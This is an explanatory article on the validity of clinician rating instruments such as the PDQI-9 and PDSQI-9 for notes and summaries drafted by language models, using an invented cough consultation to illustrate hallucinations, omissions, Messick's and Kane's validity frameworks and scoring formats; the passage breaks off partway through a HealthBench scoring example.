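# Human rating instruments for clinical text written by language models: attributes, validity and patient safety

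## What is a clinical rating instrument, and what would make one valid?

A clinical rating instrument is a fixed set of attributes, scales and instructions that trained readers, usually clinicians, use to score clinical text. An attribute is one named quality of the text, such as accurate, thorough or succinct. The widely used PDQI-9 (2012) is for notes that physicians write themselves. Language models now draft much of the same paperwork, and the newer PDSQI-9 (2025) is for summaries that models write. A hospital may rely on such scores when choosing a drafting tool or deciding whether to keep one.

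Language models draft several kinds of clinical text. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the visit note. Other tools summarize a patient's earlier records before an appointment. According to *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which introduced the PDSQI-9, one in five patients arrives at hospital with a chart about as long as *Moby-Dick*. Models also draft discharge letters, in which a hospital tells the patient's own doctor what happened during a stay and what has to follow, and replies to patients' messages, which a clinician checks and sends. A reader can check each text against its source, which is the conversation for a visit note, the earlier notes for a summary, the hospital record for a discharge letter, and the patient's message and chart for a reply. The texts also have different readers, so an abbreviation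 that saves a colleague time in a visit note can make a reply useless to a patient.

Software can score text much faster than clinicians can, and researchers have long judged machine summaries with word-overlap metrics. ROUGE, the best known, counts how many words a draft shares with a reference text written by a person. If the reference contains "dry cough for three weeks", a draft with "non-productive cough lasting 3 weeks" shares two of the five words, *cough* and *weeks*, and scores 0.4. A draft with "dry cough for three months" shares four and scores 0.8. The correct draft scores half as much as the wrong one because ROUGE gives every word the same weight and does not account for meaning. ROUGE also needs a reference, and two good clinicians will write different good notes about the same visit.

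### The parts of an instrument

An invented consultation will serve to take an instrument apart. A woman of 61 tells her doctor that she has been coughing for three weeks and that nothing comes up. She started lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, five weeks ago. One evening last week her lips swelled, and the swelling had gone by morning. The doctor tells her to stop lisinopril, prescribes amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug of another family, and asks her to come back in two weeks for a blood-pressure check. An AI scribe drafts three lines:

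> Non-productive cough for three weeks; started lisinopril five weeks ago.
> Chest clear on examination.
> Stop lisinopril, start amlodipine; recheck blood pressure in two weeks.

"Non-productive cough" is a harmless rewording of what the patient said, because it keeps her meaning and a clinician will read it correctly.

"Chest clear on examination" is a hallucination, meaning content that the source does not support. The conversation never mentions an examination. The doctor may have listened to the chest without speaking, in which case the line is true, but the recording still does not support it. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) classes a plausible finding about a patient as an unsupported claim if the evidence does not document it. The rubric treats inference differently. If the scribe had written "cough possibly due to lisinopril",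 that would not count as a failure, even though nobody said it in the conversation, because the inference is clinically defensible and suitably hedged. The PDSQI-9 defines hallucinations as "falsifications or fabrications". Under that definition, "three months" in place of three weeks would be a falsification and the chest examination a fabrication, but raters would have to decide for themselves whether a reasonable inference counts as either.

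The missing lip swelling is an omission, meaning relevant content in the source that the text leaves out. Lisinopril and related drugs can cause swelling of the lips and throat, which in rare cases closes the airway. A doctor who knows about the swelling would not prescribe lisinopril or a closely related drug again, but one who knows only about the cough might see the drug as a nuisance and do so. Raters have to judge what a clinician needs before calling a gap an omission, because a scribe should leave out irrelevant details, such as a complaint about the car park. A rater who reads the three lines without the transcript may find the invented examination suspicious but cannot tell that the lip swelling is missing.

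An instrument for rating this note starts with a construct, a quality that its makers want to measure but that nobody can observe directly. Here it might be how well the note prepares the next clinician to treat this patient. The makers then break the construct into attributes, such as accurate, thorough and succinct, and give each one a scale, the set of scores a rater can choose from. Five-point scales are common, and the PDSQI-9 also uses yes-or-no scales for some of its attributes.

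Anchors are the written descriptions of what a given mark means. In the scale for factual accuracy that Jiang and colleagues propose, a 1 is for a response with an error that could directly harm the patient. A 2 covers significant errors without immediate danger, and also plausible but unsupported fabrications. A 3 allows minor slips of no clinical consequence, and a 4 requires accuracy throughout. For a 5 the response must also keep documented findings, inferences and general knowledge apart wherever mixing them up would change the clinical picture. On these anchors the invented chest examination earns the note a 2. A rater without anchors could as easily give it a 4, on the reasoning that two lines out of three are right. (The anchors are provisional, and Jiang and colleagues have yet to test them for reliability or validity.)

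The instructions cover what the anchors leave open, such as whether the rater opens the transcript, which reader the note is for, and what to do when one error affects several attributes. In the last case, Jiang and colleagues have the rater write the error down once and then identify every score it affects. Raters are also part of the instrument, because a score depends on who gives it and how they were trained. For the PDSQI-9, senior physicians first scored three example cases, which the other raters then used as reference material in their training.

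The instrument's output is a score. A rater might give the cough note 2 for accurate, 2 for thorough and 5 for succinct. These ratings average 3, a middling score for a note that includes an invented examination and omits a warning sign.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which scores reflect differences between texts rather than differences between raters or occasions. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. Scores can be highly reliable without measuring that construct at all.

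Suppose two physicians score three notes for accuracy from 1 to 5 without seeing the transcripts. Note A contains two statements that its transcript does not support, note B one, and note C none. Both physicians give A a 5, B a 4 and C a 2, because A reads smoothly and C is a clumsy string of fragments. They agree perfectly, so the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance in the scores that comes from differences between the notes, is 1. But the scores measure fluency, and their correlation with the number of unsupported statements is +0.98, whereas a measure of accuracy would have a negative correlation.

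Poor reliability also makes individual ratings hard to interpret. If one physician gives a note 5 and another gives it 1, neither rating alone is a sound measure of the note's accuracy, although an average over many raters may still be usable.

Research on tests has still tended to focus on reliability. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, Kane (1990) repeats an explanation from the measurement specialists Feldt and Brennan that the mathematics of error is rigorous and reliability depends on the test data alone, whereas studying validity requires subjective judgement. A team rating clinical text can compute agreement from its scores in an afternoon, but someone has to go through the transcripts to find out whether the scores reflect the errors in the text.

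### Messick's six aspects

The makers of the PDSQI-9 organised their validation around the work of the psychologist Samuel Messick. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick rejected an older scheme that split validity into separate and interchangeable types. He argued that there is one validity, construct validity, and that any evidence bearing on what a score means contributes to it. He was writing mainly about educational and psychological tests, but he used "score" for any summary of observed performance, including ratings, clinical appraisals and measures of product quality, so the term covers a mark given to a visit note.

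Messick names two major threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when an assessment leaves out something that belongs to the construct. For example, an instrument with attributes for style and structure but none for missing content would underrepresent the quality of a note. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something outside the construct affects the scores, as fluency did for the two physicians. Messick expects every assessment to have both problems to some degree. He also warns that people can reasonably disagree about what is irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but an essential part of a broader construct such as "mathematical power". Similarly, plain wording has little to do with whether a visit note is accurate, but it is arguably half of the quality of a reply to a patient. What counts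 as irrelevant depends on how the instrument's makers define the construct, which is a good reason to write the definition down before scoring begins.

Messick then distinguishes six aspects of construct validity. The tests in the table apply them to an instrument for visit notes.

| Aspect | What it concerns | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the attributes are relevant to the construct and cover its important parts | List what the next clinician needs from a note, and look for needs that fall under no attribute |
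| Substantive | Whether the process behind a mark is the one that the score presumes | Have raters think aloud, and see whether they check the note against the transcript before they score accuracy |
| Structural | Whether the way marks combine matches the way the parts of the construct fit together | See whether a 5 for succinct can make up for a 2 for accurate, and decide whether it should |
| Generalisability | Whether scores keep their meaning across raters, occasions, tasks and settings | Have other raters score the same notes, then repeat the exercise in another specialty |
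| External | Whether scores relate to other measures as the construct predicts | Compare accuracy scores with an independent count of errors, and with a measure of fluency that should matter little |
| Consequential | What follows, intended or not, when people interpret and use the scores | Look for harm after a hospital acts on the scores, and trace it to anything that the instrument missed |

Two of these aspects need care when applied to clinical text instead of examinations. Messick's substantive aspect concerns the test-taker's mental work. A note written by a language model has no test-taker in that sense, and the nearest equivalent is the rater's reading, which is why the table includes having raters think aloud. The PDSQI-9's developers instead examined whether scores for attributes such as succinct and organized varied with the length of the source notes, as theory about the difficulty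 of summarising would predict. That is a reasonable check, but raters could produce the expected pattern of scores without checking any facts.

Under Messick's consequential aspect, harm from using a score counts against its validity only when the harm comes from one of the two threats to validity. If a scribe writes poor notes, a low score may lose its vendor a contract, but that harm raises no doubt about the measurement. If a hospital picks the scribe with the most fluent notes and then loses track of a patient's swollen lips because no attribute covered omissions, the harm comes from a gap in the instrument.

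Messick puts reliability, meaning agreement among raters and stability over occasions, under generalisability, one of his six aspects of validity. A high ICC is therefore evidence for validity, but only for that aspect.

### Kane's chain of inferences

Messick's list does not show where to start. Michael Kane, then at the testing organisation ACT, thought the field's practical weakness was that the literature gave plenty of guidance on how to collect each kind of evidence but very little on which kind a particular case required. He warned in 1990 that people therefore choose evidence for its convenience, and in the worst case pick one easy kind and treat it as sufficient.

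Kane's remedy was to set out the chain of claims that leads from a rater's mark to a decision, with the evidence for each link. Kane called the chain the interpretive argument and the case for it the validity argument. In its later form the chain has four inferences, which Brennan (2013) lists in *Commentary on “Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores”* as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision rules. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, explains the assumption behind each inference and the evidence that usually supports it. The cough note's 2 for accuracy can illustrate all four.

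Scoring is the step from the note to the mark, and it assumes that the 2 captures what matters about the note's accuracy. Evidence for this assumption comes from how the instrument's makers wrote and tried out the attributes and response options, and how they chose and trained the raters. If the rater overlooked the invented examination, the validity argument fails at this step, before any statistical analysis.

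Generalisation is the inference from this mark to the marks that the scribe's notes would receive across the whole range of visits and from other raters. One note about a cough is almost no evidence about notes on pregnancies or psychiatric reviews. The evidence the primer lists for this inference is the sampling plan, the number of cases, agreement between raters and internal consistency, which is how closely the attributes vary together.

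Extrapolation extends the argument from the rating exercise to the clinic. The next clinician to read the text may skim it, without the transcript or the uninterrupted time that a rater may have. Support for this step comes from realistic rating conditions, correlations with other measures of the same quality, and comparisons between groups that ought to differ. Jiang and colleagues caution that a score on their rubric is a judgement about one response under set conditions and gives no direct evidence of benefit to patients.

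The decision is the last step, and it needs its own justification. Suppose the hospital will adopt any scribe whose notes average at least 4 for accuracy. A scribe that earns 5 on nine notes and 1 on the tenth averages (9 × 5 + 1) / 10 = 4.6 and passes, although by the anchors above, one in ten of its notes contains an error that could directly harm a patient. The rule can be a bad one even when the ratings are accurate, consistent and true to clinical practice.

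Because every link must hold and strong evidence for one does not support the others, effort should go where the doubt is greatest. Kane and Mislevy, in their chapter for Ercikan and Pellegrino's volume on how test takers arrive at their responses, recommend stating the interpretation as explicitly as possible, reviewing existing evidence to find the most questionable assumptions, and testing those hardest. An interpretation that survives every reasonable challenge can be accepted until new evidence casts doubt on part of it.

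Messick valued Kane's method but found a gap in it. Kane had illustrated it with a placement test that sends students either to remedial algebra or to calculus, and had examined seven assumptions behind the test. Messick pointed out that none of them dealt with the structural aspect, so nobody had to consider whether strength in some algebra skills should offset weakness in others. A coherent argument can still omit a step that its author never thought of. Checking an argument against the six aspects helps find such omissions, and would catch cases like the cough note, where a 5 for brevity pulled two failing marks up to an average of 3.

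### Validity of an interpretation and a use

Messick and Kane disagree about method, but both hold that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of test scores, not to the test. For Messick, the meaning of a score and any action that meaning implies must be valid. The first of eight general points in Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) is that validators evaluate proposed interpretations and uses, not the test or the scores themselves. More ambitious claims need more support. Evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use based on it, and rejecting a use need not discredit the interpretation.

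Some specialists would go further and divide validity into two concepts. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, the support for what scores mean and the support for how people use them, and that the confusion has held back both theory and practice. The dispute makes little difference to a hospital. It needs one body of evidence that the scores measure accuracy and another that its adoption rule is sensible, whether it uses Cizek's vocabulary or Kane's.

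In both vocabularies, the phrase "a validated instrument" is incomplete without the kind of text being rated, just as "a sufficient dose" is incomplete without the patient and the illness. The PDSQI-9 paper, for example, describes the PDQI-9 as validated for notes that clinicians write but not designed for the particular problems of summaries by language models.

An example of a complete claim is that when trained physicians score adult primary-care notes with access to the transcript, their accuracy scores separate better notes from worse ones well enough to choose between two scribes. That claim could be well supported even if there were no support for another claim about the same scores, such as that a doctor may sign the winning scribe's notes without reading them.

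## Where do the attributes come from, and what do they leave out?

An instrument can support claims only about the qualities that its attributes cover. A few experts usually choose the attributes with a particular kind of text and reader in mind, and later teams tend to adapt an existing list. For example, most of the PDSQI-9's attributes go back to adjectives that hospital clinicians chose in 2008 to describe notes written by doctors.

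### From 22 adjectives to nine attributes

The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI) appeared in 2008 with 22 items. Its developers collected adjectives for good documentation from the literature and from clinicians, then sorted them with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items whose ratings rise and fall together. Stetson, Bakken and colleagues (2012) cut the list to nine items in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)*. The table traces the adjectives through to the PDSQI-9. Its first column uses the four groups from *Quality of outpatient clinical notes* (Hanson, Stephens and colleagues, 2012), which lists 23 different adjectives, one more than the original PDQI's 22 items.

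| PDQI (2008) | PDQI-9 (2012) | PDSQI-9 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| well-formed, clear, uncluttered, organized, structured, non-redundant, synthesized | organized, synthesized | organized, synthesized |
| comprehensible, legible, coherent, useful, correct, consistent | comprehensible, useful, internally consistent | comprehensible, useful |
| up-to-date, complete, accurate, thorough, current, relevant | up-to-date, accurate, thorough | accurate, thorough |
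| brief, concise, succinct, focused | succinct | succinct |
| none | none | cited, stigmatizing |

The 2012 list keeps at least one adjective from every group, and several of the discarded words reappear in its descriptions of an ideal note. An organized note is "well-formed and structured", a useful one is "extremely relevant", and a succinct one is free of redundancy.

Whether such pruning loses anything depends on how the items relate to the construct. Brief, concise and succinct measure the same thing, so little is lost by keeping only one of them. Other attributes cover different parts of the construct, and adding more items on one part does not make up for leaving out another. *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, which describes a 2026 instrument for discharge letters, takes this second view, treating medical content, organisation and language as complementary components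 of quality rather than signs of one underlying quality.

Accuracy, thoroughness and being up to date seem to be separate components of note quality, even though they were grouped together in 2008. Ratings of doctors' notes may well rise and fall together on all three, because a conscientious doctor tends to manage them all. But a language model can copy last month's potassium result correctly and miss this morning's, so its note can be accurate without being up to date.

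Stetson and colleagues tested the nine items on three types of hospital document (admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries), and all their raters were physicians. They called for trials in other institutions and specialties and with notes written by other professions, and for separate tools to detect redundancy.

Many later teams have instead edited the list to suit a new task, and several have dropped "up-to-date". *Natural Language Processing–Enabled and Conventional Data Capture Methods* (2016), which compared ways of entering notes into a record, left it out because it had no meaning when raters were comparing test documents with a model answer. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (2026) also removed it, and added "free from hallucination" and "free from bias". It still reports a PDQI-9 score, although its version has ten items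 and a maximum of 50, compared with 45 for the original. *Nurse-Led Ambient AI Scribe for Patient Safety Incident Investigation Reports (Project NARRATE)* (2026) uses eight attributes, including a new one for fairness and balance, but neither "up-to-date" nor "accurate". A high score on those eight is therefore no evidence that the incident reports were true. Anyone comparing "PDQI" results across studies first needs to know which items each study used.

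The PDSQI-9's developers dropped "up-to-date" and "internally consistent" because, in their view, changes to other attributes covered them. This is roughly right for "up-to-date", but the case for dropping "internally consistent" is weaker. The published table of definitions places "up-to-date" under "organized", which is odd because a summary can be well organized and still present old results. However, under the scoring instructions for "accurate", raters should also treat as a problem any statement that was once correct but no longer holds when the model writes the summary, such as a suspected COVID infection that later tests ruled out. A missing new result would count against "thorough".

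### Nine experts and three rounds

In a Delphi study, experts usually answer separately over several rounds, seeing a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. The PDSQI-9's developers describe their process as "semi-Delphi". It had three rounds and a panel of nine: three physicians who also specialise in clinical information systems, two software developers, a quality improvement specialist, two data scientists and a computer scientist with expertise in computational linguistics. The experts behind the redesign came from two universities, a health system (UW Health) and an electronic health record company (Epic Systems).

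In the first round the panel reviewed the literature and chose the PDQI-9 as its benchmark. It listed what a good summary of several notes needs, along with known weaknesses of language models such as hallucinations, omissions and irrelevant content, and matched these to existing attributes where it could. It then made the two deletions and two additions. Cited covers references that link each statement to its source note. Stigmatizing covers language that casts doubt on patients or blames them, such as "she claims to be in pain". Raters answer yes or no for Stigmatizing, once for the original notes and once for the summary, to separate bias that the model introduced from bias that it copied.

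The second round produced the definitions and the instructions for scoring on a five-point scale. In the third, three senior physicians from different specialties tested the instrument, and the panel settled their disagreements. Testing continued until all three accepted the wording. On this basis, *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* presents the instrument's content validity as secure.

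The three testers were the panel's three physicians, who had helped write the definitions and later trained the raters. Their agreement shows that people who had worked on the instructions for months understood them alike, but it gives little idea of how a newcomer would read them. A later result suggests that some of the wording was harder than it looked. Before scoring "synthesized", raters had to decide whether the notes offered any opportunity to combine facts into a higher-level statement, and they were unanimous for only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

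Still, the process gives reasonable support to the claim that the nine attributes are relevant to a physician opening an unfamiliar chart. The summaries were for a provider about to see a patient for the first time, who needs to know what happened with other providers. The panel's three practising physicians know what that reader looks for, and its data scientists and developers know how models fail. But the process can't support a claim that the attributes cover what a good summary needs, because the panel included no nurses, patients or patient safety specialists. Although a panel can reject a bad attribute that a member proposes, it has no way to notice a missing one that no member would think of.

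### Attributes from published studies

A literature review draws on more people than a panel does. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people had judged the output of language models. They sorted the qualities that those studies measured into 17 dimensions under five principles, whose initials spell QUEST:

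| Principle | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Quality of information | accuracy, relevance, currency, comprehensiveness, consistency, agreement, usefulness |
| Understanding and reasoning | understanding, reasoning |
| Expression style and persona | clarity, empathy |
| Safety and harm | bias, harm, self-awareness, fabrication (with falsification and plagiarism) |
| Trust and confidence | trust, satisfaction |

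QUEST has dimensions for harm and for trust and satisfaction, which the PDSQI-9 lacks. It also covers currency, which is close to the PDSQI-9's "up-to-date" attribute. However, it has no dimension for organisation and includes conciseness only as a concept related to clarity, although both matter a great deal to a doctor who has ten minutes to read a long chart.

The applications covered by the review help explain the gaps in the list. Clinical decision support, medical education and examinations, patient education, and answering patients' questions made up 87.5% of them. In most of that work a person asks a question and a model answers it, so evaluators care whether the model understood the question and responded with empathy. A chart summary has to be faithful to a set of notes, and empathy matters little. A review also records what researchers chose to measure, which may be what was easy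 to ask about, so how often a dimension appears in the literature is weak evidence that readers need it.

The same word can also mean different things on different lists. In the PDQI-9, a note is internally consistent if no part contradicts another. In QUEST, consistency means that a model gives equally good answers to similar queries, which no rater can judge from a single text. QUEST covers self-contradiction under agreement. Tam and colleagues adapted most of QUEST's definitions from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, and found that only a limited number of studies had reported the checklists their evaluators used. QUEST therefore gives developers names and short definitions, but they still have to write the anchors.

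The PDSQI-9 seems to have borrowed part of QUEST. Its paper cites the review and defines fabrication, meaning wholly invented but plausible information, in almost the same words. Its definition of falsification differs in a small but useful way. QUEST's definition covers "changing or omitting critical details", so a missing fact could count as falsification. The PDSQI-9's mentions only changed details and leaves omissions to the attribute "thorough", so a rater who follows it has one place to record that the scribe left the swollen lips out of the invented cough note.

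### Attributes from the people who use the notes

Hanson and colleagues objected that a small group of hospital clinicians had generated the PDQI's items without explicitly including the views of patients, nurses or administrators, and that hospital notes may differ from those of outpatient clinics. Between 2009 and 2011 they asked users directly, through focus groups and interviews with 163 people at six facilities of the US military health system: 61 clinicians who write notes, 52 nurses and other staff who work from them, 31 patients and caregivers, and 19 administrators, including patient safety managers. At least two investigators reviewed the coding of every transcript, and the team kept recruiting until new sessions produced no new themes.

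The four groups largely agreed that a good note should be clear, organised, accurate and sufficiently complete, and should give a continuous account from one visit to the next. Most of these qualities match items in the PDQI-9. The groups differed on what a note should contain. Nurses wanted a record of the care and teaching the patient had received, information from other professions, additions by patients, and infection alerts. Patients wanted the note to include their own priorities and a description of what to expect, such as side effects. Only clinicians and administrators cared whether staff could translate the note into billing codes.

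Patients or nurses on the PDSQI-9 panel might have approved the same nine attributes, since hardly anyone objects to "accurate" or "thorough". People disagree about what a text must include to count as thorough. A rating instrument defines this in its anchors and instructions, so input from patients and nurses may matter more there.

The PDQI-9 defines a thorough note as one that documents all the issues "of importance to the patient". To judge thoroughness with the PDSQI-9, raters look for pertinent omissions, meaning missing information that the intended provider needs and that would prompt some action. In the example given to raters, a consultant has advised the family doctor to order a bone-density scan. Leaving this out is a pertinent omission because the doctor has to act. If the consultant has already ordered the scan, leaving that out is only potentially pertinent. This rule is sensible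 for a doctor's summary, but a nurse who has to explain the scan to the patient could reasonably class both omissions as pertinent.

Even "accurate" meant different things to different groups. Clinicians, nurses and administrators mostly meant that the facts were correct and current. Patients meant that the note was honest and included what they had told the clinician. By the patients' standard, the cough note is inaccurate because it leaves out the lip swelling the woman described. Under definitions like those of the PDSQI-9, this omission would lower the score for "thorough" but not the score for "accurate".

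The study has limits as a source of attributes. All the participants used one health system, and most of the patients had never seen a note about themselves. Interviewers were also instructed to show patients the themes that health care providers had already raised, which may have steered some answers towards agreement. The points patients raised themselves, such as their own priorities, are therefore more persuasive than the points they agreed with.

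Hanson and colleagues planned to build an instrument from these perspectives. *QNOTE* describes an instrument that scores 12 elements of an outpatient note and adds up the scores. Raters assess the parts of a note instead of its general qualities, which makes a missing part harder to overlook. But the raters in the published test were 16 practising physicians, so the scores still came from one kind of reader.

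In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026) had parents as well as clinicians rate summaries written for families. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, used the records of 50 children in a cardiac intensive care unit to summarise the changes between two consecutive daily notes in six to eight sentences. Eight paediatric cardiologists and ten parents of heart patients, none with a medical background, rated the summaries with the notes available. Two cardiologists and two parents rated each summary.

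The two groups scored different attributes on scales from 1 to 4. Physicians rated accuracy, completeness, the need for revision and clinical alignment, and parents rated readability. Both rated helpfulness. Parents gave the summaries an average of 3.29 on three questions about how much the text helped or would help them (3.25, 3.26 and 3.36). Physicians gave 2.97 when asked how helpful the text would be for a family. The difference is statistically significant but is only about a third of a point. The questions also differed, since parents described their own experience and physicians had to guess at a family's.

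Han and colleagues conclude that assessments without parents may underestimate what such summaries are worth to families. Their data fit that conclusion, but other explanations are possible. The parents were more familiar and comfortable with language models than the physicians were, and they were reading about other people's children. They also rated the text easy to read (3.36), although a standard formula placed it at US grade level 10.6, above the grades 6 to 8 requested in the prompt. Parents with weaker reading skills might have scored it lower. A parent who finds a summary helpful may also not know what it left out. Physicians rated completeness at 3.04, but the parents were not asked about it.

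An instrument for family summaries therefore needs ratings from both parents, who can better judge whether a text helps them, and clinicians, who can better judge whether it is correct. The study doesn't show what parents would have chosen to rate, since the researchers wrote the questions.

Readers of different professions can also disagree on an attribute that appears in every version of the list. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* (2026), psychologists gave an AI scribe's notes 3.7 for succinctness and physicians gave 4.7, though both groups' overall averages were 4.3. The samples are small (12 and 18 ratings), and the scribe may write longer notes about psychology sessions. But if the difference does come from the readers, an overall average would hide it.

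### Measuring content validity

Developers who quantify expert judgement of their attributes usually use the content validity index. Experts rate the relevance of each attribute to the construct on a four-point scale, and the item-level index is the share of them who choose 3 or 4. The index for the whole instrument is the average of the item-level values. *Validation of the Simplified Chinese Clear Communication Index Using Diabetes Education Materials* gives the usual thresholds. Each item should reach at least 0.78 with more than five experts, and 1 with five or fewer, which means every expert must choose 3 or 4. The average should be above 0.90.

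Suppose that nine experts who had no part in the PDSQI-9 rate the relevance of its nine attributes, with these invented results:

| Attributes | Experts choosing 3 or 4 | Item-level index |
|---|---|---|
| accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, synthesized | 9 of 9 | 1.00 |
| succinct, cited | 8 of 9 | 0.89 |
| stigmatizing | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |

Every attribute reaches the minimum, though stigmatizing barely does. The average is (6 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.89 + 0.78) / 9 = 0.95, which passes comfortably. A stricter version of the index is the share of attributes that all the experts find relevant. Here that is 6 / 9 = 0.67, below the usual benchmark of 0.8. Because the same ratings can pass one version and fail the other, a report of "the content validity index" should say which version it used.

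*Exploring the application of generative artificial intelligence in nursing* reports an average value of 0.972 and a strict value of 0.833 from six experts for a questionnaire on generative AI in nursing. These values would result if five of every six items had unanimous support and the sixth lacked one expert's vote, since (5 × 1 + 0.833) / 6 = 0.972.

An attribute can be relevant without being necessary. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (2026) therefore asked its 42 panellists about both relevance and necessity, and also calculated a content validity ratio, (Nₑ − N/2) / (N/2), where N is the number of panellists and Nₑ the number who call an item necessary. The ratio is 0 when exactly half do and 1 when all do. The paper required a ratio of 0.429, which takes 30 votes, since (30 − 21) / 21 = 0.429. If all nine experts in the example found succinct relevant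 but only four thought it necessary, its index would be 1 and its ratio (4 − 4.5) / 4.5 = −0.11.

Neither number shows whether the list is missing an attribute. If the developers in the example deleted stigmatizing, the average index would rise from 0.95 to 0.97, even though the instrument would cover less. The result also depends on who votes. If four of nine physicians find a proposed attribute for infection alerts relevant, its index is 0.44. Adding three nurses who all find it relevant raises the index only to 7 / 12 = 0.58, and the attribute still fails. A panel that includes several kinds of reader should report the index for each kind separately.

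The PDSQI-9's developers report neither number and base their claim on the testers' agreement. Stetson and colleagues do not list either number among their main measures for the PDQI-9. Asking the original PDSQI-9 panel for ratings now would be of little use, because people who have argued their way to a consensus will naturally rate the result as relevant. New experts would have to say what they think a summary needs before seeing the list, and then rate the attributes independently.

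### One attribute too few and one too many

Messick's two threats to validity, construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance, give a more direct test of the selection of attributes. Dropping "internally consistent" is a case of underrepresentation. Suppose one clinic's note records a penicillin allergy, another's records no known allergies, and a model's summary repeats both, several paragraphs apart. Each statement traces back to a note, as the top score for "accurate" requires. The raters' instructions also say that repeating a provider's own mistake is neither fabrication nor falsification. Nothing is missing, so the score for "thorough" does not fall either.

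Under the PDQI-9, a rater would mark this summary down for contradicting itself. The PDSQI-9's developers linked consistency to "synthesized", but the anchors for that attribute concern grouping and reasoning, and raters score it only if they think the notes call for some synthesis. Some raters would no doubt penalise the contradiction under some attribute, perhaps "accurate", because one of the entries must be out of date. They would not all choose the same attribute, though, and other raters would not penalise it at all. Dropping consistency is also unfortunate because contradictions are most likely in summaries of notes by several authors. If the attribute were restored, its anchors would have to reward a summary that points out the conflict between the records, because that is the most useful information it could give the next doctor.

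The panel had good reason to include the attribute "cited", because links to the source let a clinician check a suspicious statement in seconds. But a summary with no citations receives a 1, however good its text is. Two summaries with identical sentences can therefore differ by four points on this attribute because only one product displays links. In the validation study, which included deliberately poor summaries, the middle half of the scores for "cited" ran from 1 to 5, a wider spread than for any other attribute.

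The developers' phrase "summarization quality" could mean how well a summary informs the doctor or how safely the doctor can rely on it. The links are relevant only to the second meaning, so if the construct is the first, this variance is irrelevant.

The choice can affect which product a hospital buys. Suppose the lip swelling of the woman with the cough had been recorded, and two products summarise her chart for a new doctor. The first leaves out the swelling but cites every line. Under the anchors, it scores 3 for thorough because of a single pertinent omission, and can score 5 for everything else. The second includes the swelling but has no citations, so it scores 1 for cited and 5 for everything else. If the hospital averages the eight attributes with five-point scales, the first product gets (7 × 5 + 3) / 8 = 4.75 and the second gets (7 × 5 + 1) / 8 = 4.5, so the hospital would buy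 the first even though it omits a warning sign.

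## How should each attribute be scored, and can the scores be added up?

In the example of the two products, the hospital bought the one whose summary left out a warning sign. That choice depended on the instrument's five-point scale for each attribute and on the hospital's decision to average the scores. Some other scales and ways of combining scores would have reversed it.

### One note in four formats

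The invented cough note contains one line the conversation does not support ("Chest clear on examination") and omits the patient's swollen lips. Its result depends on the scoring format.

| Format | What the rater decides | Result for the cough note |
|---|---|---|
| Five points, with only the ends described | How accurate the note is, from "not at all" to "extremely" | Anywhere from 2 to 4 for accuracy |
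| Five points, each described | Which description fits the note's accuracy | 2, on the anchors of Jiang and colleagues |
| Yes/no item | Whether any statement lacks support in the conversation | Yes, so the note fails |
| Criteria for this case | Whether the note records the lip swelling, the change of drug and so on | 0.36 out of 1, with the points set out below |

The PDQI-9 uses the first format. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, which applied it to notes written by a language model, describes a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") for all nine attributes, so totals run from 9 to 45. Such a scale takes minutes to write and fits any note. But without anchors for the points in between, two raters who both spot the invented examination can still give scores two points apart.

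Describing every point on the scale gives raters the missing guidance, and the descriptions can refer to clinical risk. *Beyond WER* (2026) compares scribes' notes with a reference note that clinicians have checked. On its scale, a 5 requires every safety-critical claim to be right, including warning signs, numbers and contraindications, and a 4 allows only slips that don't affect clinical decisions. The cough note would score at most 3 because it leaves out the lip swelling. But someone has to write five descriptions for each attribute, and real notes will still fall between them. A shorter scale needs fewer descriptions. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* used three levels (poor, good and excellent), each defined for every measure before rating began.

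Raters can't disagree over middle scores on a yes/no item, but the item also can't show how many problems a note has or how serious they are. A rater who answers yes to "does the note contain an unsupported statement?" for the cough note would also answer yes for a note with ten such statements. The answer is also the same whether the unsupported statement is a normal chest finding or a wrong dose.

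With case-specific criteria, a clinician who knows the consultation makes the difficult judgement that the lip swelling matters and writes a criterion for it before the rating starts. The rater then only has to look for it in the note. This helps most with omissions, because a rater asked only whether a note is "thorough" has to work out what it should have contained.

### Scoring the criteria for a case

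The best-known collection of case-specific criteria is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025 to test how language models respond to health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria each. Only one of HealthBench's seven themes covers work such as summarising notes, but its scoring method can be used for any text.

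Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the text should contain, and negative points penalise something it should not. A criterion with negative points counts as met when the fault is present. The formula is:

score = (sum of the points of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points)

Suppose a physician writes five criteria for the cough visit.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Contribution |
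|---|---|---|---|
| Records that the patient's lips swelled last week | +10 | no | 0 |
| Records that lisinopril stops and amlodipine starts | +8 | yes | +8 |
| Records a dry cough of three weeks | +4 | yes | +4 |
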